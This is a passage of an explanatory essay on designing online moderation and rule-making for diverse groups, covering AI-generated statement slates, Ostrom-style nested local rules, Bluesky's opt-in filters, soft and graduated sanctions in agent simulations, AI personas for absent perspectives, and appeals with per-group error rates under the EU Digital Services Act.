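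The method builds the slate one statement at a time. At each step, it looks for the statement and group of 20 people that make the lowest rating in the group as high as possible. It adds that statement, sets those 20 people aside, and repeats the search among the rest. Fish and colleagues proved that the resulting slate meets a standard they call balanced justified representation, provided the LLM finds the best statements and predicts people's ratings perfectly.

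If 20 people would all rate some statement at 5 or more out of 6, the method guarantees only that at least one of them is matched with a statement that he or she rates at 5 or more. The other 19 could end up with statements they dislike. This could happen to the members who want readers to decide. If one of them also likes a statement about removal, and the method counts that person among that statement's supporters, the remaining 19 are too few for the guarantee to apply to them.

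Fish and colleagues tested the method on abortion policy. They collected the opinions of 100 Americans, produced five statements, and asked 100 new people to rate them. They then matched 20 raters to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of these raters, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented.

Much of this success may come from having five statements instead of one. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for five statements, 78 people gave their matched statement one of the top two ratings. The researchers also matched people to statements after seeing their ratings, which inflates the results for both slates. The trial didn't include a single consensus text, so it can't show how much better a slate is.

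The later paper *Generative Social Choice* (2025) deals with statements that take up different amounts of space. It points out that a slate with one statement for a proposal and one against can mislead readers if far more people hold one view than the other. Its stricter standard gives each opinion space in proportion to how many people hold it.

Polis keeps still more of the disagreement, because it maps which participants vote alike and which statements divide them. Someone has to interpret the map, though, and *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas et al., 2024) estimates that a thorough analysis typically takes dozens of hours for each discussion.

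The main drawback of slates and maps is that they don't produce a decision. The forum still has to tell its moderator what to do about insults. A single statement can settle that, but when Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing one, the statements that agents were most likely to accept as representing their users tended to be vague, and the most specific ones lost support. A group could use a slate to see what people want and then vote on a specific rule, so that the losing views at least remain on record.

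### A small common core with local rules

If members want different rules, the forum could let each of its parts choose its own. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation water for generations without exhausting them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she observed that larger systems often had nested institutions. For example, the farmers on one canal might make its rules, while a wider body dealt with matters that affected several canals.

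On a platform, nesting would mean a few rules for everyone and further rules for each community. Suppose there are eleven kinds of post, made up of threats and ten harmless kinds. Everybody wants to ban threats, and each of five communities also objects to two of the harmless kinds, with no overlap between communities. A single rulebook that satisfied every community would ban all eleven kinds. If the platform bans only threats and each community bans the two kinds it objects to, each community permits eight kinds, and all ten harmless kinds remain available somewhere.

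Platforms can also let individuals decide some of what gets hidden from them. Since 2024 the social network Bluesky has let users subscribe to moderation services run by other people and choose whether to hide the posts that each service labels. Bluesky still removes some content for everyone. A mistake by one of these services affects only its subscribers, but if 90 per cent of users keep the default filter, those users won't see a post that it wrongly hides.

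Rules against some harms have to stay in the common core because a filter can't prevent those harms. If someone publishes a woman's home address, she can hide the post from herself, but others can still read it and come to her door.

A considerable strength of Ostrom's evidence is that it comes from real communities, but these had human enforcers and members who often knew one another. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, drew on her work to simulate agents that harvest a shared resource, punish one another at a loss to themselves and vote on common norms. In tests with simple programmed agents, cooperation faded once punishment stopped. This supports Ostrom's emphasis on sanctions, but each simulation had only one group, so it couldn't test nesting.

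Local rules can be oppressive. The majority in a religious community might ban criticism of its leaders, and members who disagree would have to keep quiet or leave. Galston's demand for an effective right to leave therefore applies to online communities too. Groups may also separate. If users choose filters that hide their opponents, a platform can host more opinions while each user reads fewer. Kukathas could accept that, but Mill would object that people no longer hear the other side. One remedy would be to let communities set rules for their own discussions while the platform keeps some spaces where members of all communities meet.

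### Softer and graduated responses

An enforcer can keep a rule but react more mildly when someone breaks it. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) simulated a pandemic with 100 agents, which were simple learning programs, not LLMs. Infected agents were supposed to stay away from public places. In one society, healthy agents could force infected ones into quarantine. In another, they did this less often and sometimes hinted at approval or disapproval, for example by acting coldly towards a sick agent in a café.

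| | No reactions | Penalties | Penalties and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected agents who stayed at home | 61% | 96% | 99% |
| Entropy of staying at home or going out | 0.96 bits | 0.24 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Agents vaccinated | 82% | 37% | 94% |
| Average goal satisfaction | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Hints almost eliminated forced quarantine, and agents achieved more of their goals. But they also conformed more. Whether agents stayed at home varied least in the society with hints, as measured by entropy calculated from the shares who did. The lost variety was not worth keeping in this case, since it consisted of sick agents going to cafés, but the same pressure could be harmful if the norm were about which opinions to express. Vaccination was also most common with hints, although no norm required it, so mild pressure may affect behaviour that the rule doesn't cover.

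The simulation probably exaggerates the effect of hints, because agents always understood them and never gave them dishonestly. Tzeng and colleagues kept the number of signals equal across societies, but a hint gave an agent both an immediate feeling of guilt or pleasure and a warning about future punishment, while an explicit message gave only the warning. This difference may be why explicit messages did no better than penalties alone.

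The Nextdoor and Twitter trials described earlier tried mild measures on people, but neither tested whether permitted posts became more alike.

Graduated sanctions start with a warning and become harsher if someone keeps breaking the rules. Ostrom found them in many lasting institutions, and they reduce the harm of a single mistake. But they can magnify the effect of unequal error rates. Suppose a platform closes an account after three flagged posts in a year, and two members each write 10 permitted posts a month. The moderator wrongly flags 1 per cent of the majority member's posts and 3 per cent of the minority member's, as in the earlier example. The majority member then has a 12 per cent chance of losing the account within a year, and the minority member has a 70 per cent chance.

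If each breach stops counting at the end of the month, the chances fall to about 0.1 and 3 per cent. But a persistent offender can then break the rules twice a month forever. The platform could limit this by letting only minor breaches expire. A similar change would improve Ye and Steinhardt's reliability scores for agents that report others, because their penalties for rejected reports never expire.

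### Adding absent perspectives

A group can also consider views that none of its members hold. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested an AI tool that introduces such views at a three-day student assembly on making a university more sustainable. The 19 delegates had volunteered and were already committed to the cause. The tool transcribed their small-group discussions, identified people the proposals might affect, and invented a persona for each, with a biography and objections. Typical personas were local business owners and the university staff who would have to carry out the plans.

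The delegates agreed strongly that the tool had prompted discussion of missing perspectives. The session was meant to produce questions for a panel of experts, and the tool influenced these too. Two groups asked about the effects on small businesses after reading objections from personas who owned one. The delegates found the tool's own questions less useful because they were often too general.

The study had no control group, so the delegates might have thought of small businesses anyway. They also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but other discussions they took part in that day could also explain this. The result is most useful as evidence that people will take up an AI persona's objection even when it goes against a cause they support. It resembles the earlier finding that counterarguments from an AI made discussions more balanced in groups with unequal power.

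One delegate warned that the tool could end up "acting as a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". Unlike a persona, a real business owner can correct a misunderstanding, reject a compromise and vote. Fulay and Roy also acknowledge that LLMs predict minority opinions less accurately than others and can turn them into caricatures. An organiser could reduce this risk by showing the objections to some real business owners beforehand, but an organiser who can find them could probably invite one to take part.

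### Appeals and error rates for each group

The last design keeps the same rules but tries to reduce the harm done by mistakes. In the earlier model of chilling effects, a minority member kept quiet because a 3 per cent chance of losing 40 to a wrongful sanction gave her an expected loss of 1.2, which outweighed the benefit of speaking, 1. If appeals restore two-thirds of wrongly closed accounts within a day, and she loses only 4 from a day without her account, the average loss from a wrongful sanction falls from 40 to 16 (⅓ × 40 + ⅔ × 4). Her expected loss then falls to 0.48, which is less than the benefit, so she speaks.

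An appeals process works only if people trust it before they need it. Camille Hanson, an English teacher whose appeal to Meta received an automated rejection, would have little reason to. Appeals also cost money, because people have to review them and rule-breakers will appeal too.

Successful appeals are a poor guide to which groups suffer most from mistakes. In the earlier example with two dialects, the moderator removed 278 majority posts, 98 of them wrongly, and 47 minority posts, about 29 of them wrongly. If posters appeal half of the wrongful removals in the majority dialect but only a tenth of those in the minority dialect, and all these appeals succeed, the platform reverses 18 per cent of majority removals and 6 per cent of minority ones. It then appears to treat the minority better, although 62 per cent of minority removals were wrong, compared with 35 per cent for the majority.

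A platform can avoid this problem by having people who know each dialect check a random sample of posts, including posts whose authors never appealed. With 1,000 permitted posts from each group, error rates of 1 and 3 per cent would produce about 10 and 30 mistakes, a difference that chance would rarely cause. With only 100 posts from each, the expected counts would be 1 and 3, which are too small to tell the two rates apart reliably. Covering 50 dialects would require checking about 50,000 posts. The platform would also have to know each author's group, which some people have good reasons to hide.

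The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, already requires some of this. Online platforms, except those run by the smallest companies, may not rely on automation alone to decide complaints, and very large platforms must publish figures on the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. Arabic isn't an official EU language, so these figures wouldn't have revealed the errors Facebook's terrorism filter made in Arabic. An average for all English posts could also hide a high error rate for African American English.

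Publishing error rates gives regulators, journalists and customers a reason to demand better moderation, though it doesn't correct any mistakes by itself. Members of a group would also learn whether their fear of wrongful sanctions is justified. If the rate were high, some of them might post even less until the platform lowered it.

### Matching the design to the problem

| Design | What it changes | Evidence |
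|---|---|---|
| Members write the rules | Breadth, and possibly penalties | People have written rules for a chatbot and helped set budgets; only simulated agents have lived under their own rules |
| Several statements | Neither breadth nor strictness; keeps minority views visible | Survey trial with people on one topic |
| Common core with local rules | Breadth of the rules that bind everyone | Field studies of human communities; in use on platforms |
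| Softer or graduated responses | Severity of sanctions | Some mild measures tested on platform users; hints only in simulation |
| Absent perspectives | Neither breadth nor strictness; adds views before a decision | 19 students, without a control group |
| Appeals and error rates | Chance and cost of wrongful sanctions | In use, but effect on diversity untested |

The designs solve different problems, as the banned video on breast self-examination shows. If the rule forbids all nudity, an appeal will only confirm that the video breaks it. A milder sanction would save the user's account, but the platform would still remove the video. A slate or an AI persona could bring the patients' objection to the people who set the rule, but those people might ignore it. Local rules would let a health community show the video at once, though only to its own members. To show it to everyone, the platform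 would have to change the general rule, and a vote of all users might not change it if most of them have never needed such a video.

If the rule already has an exception for medical images and the moderator fails to apply it, appeals and published error rates become better options than rewriting the rule. An appeal could restore the video within hours, and a published error rate for medical posts could show whether the moderator keeps making the same mistake with other patients. Rewriting the rule would take longer and might not help, because the moderator could misapply the new wording too.
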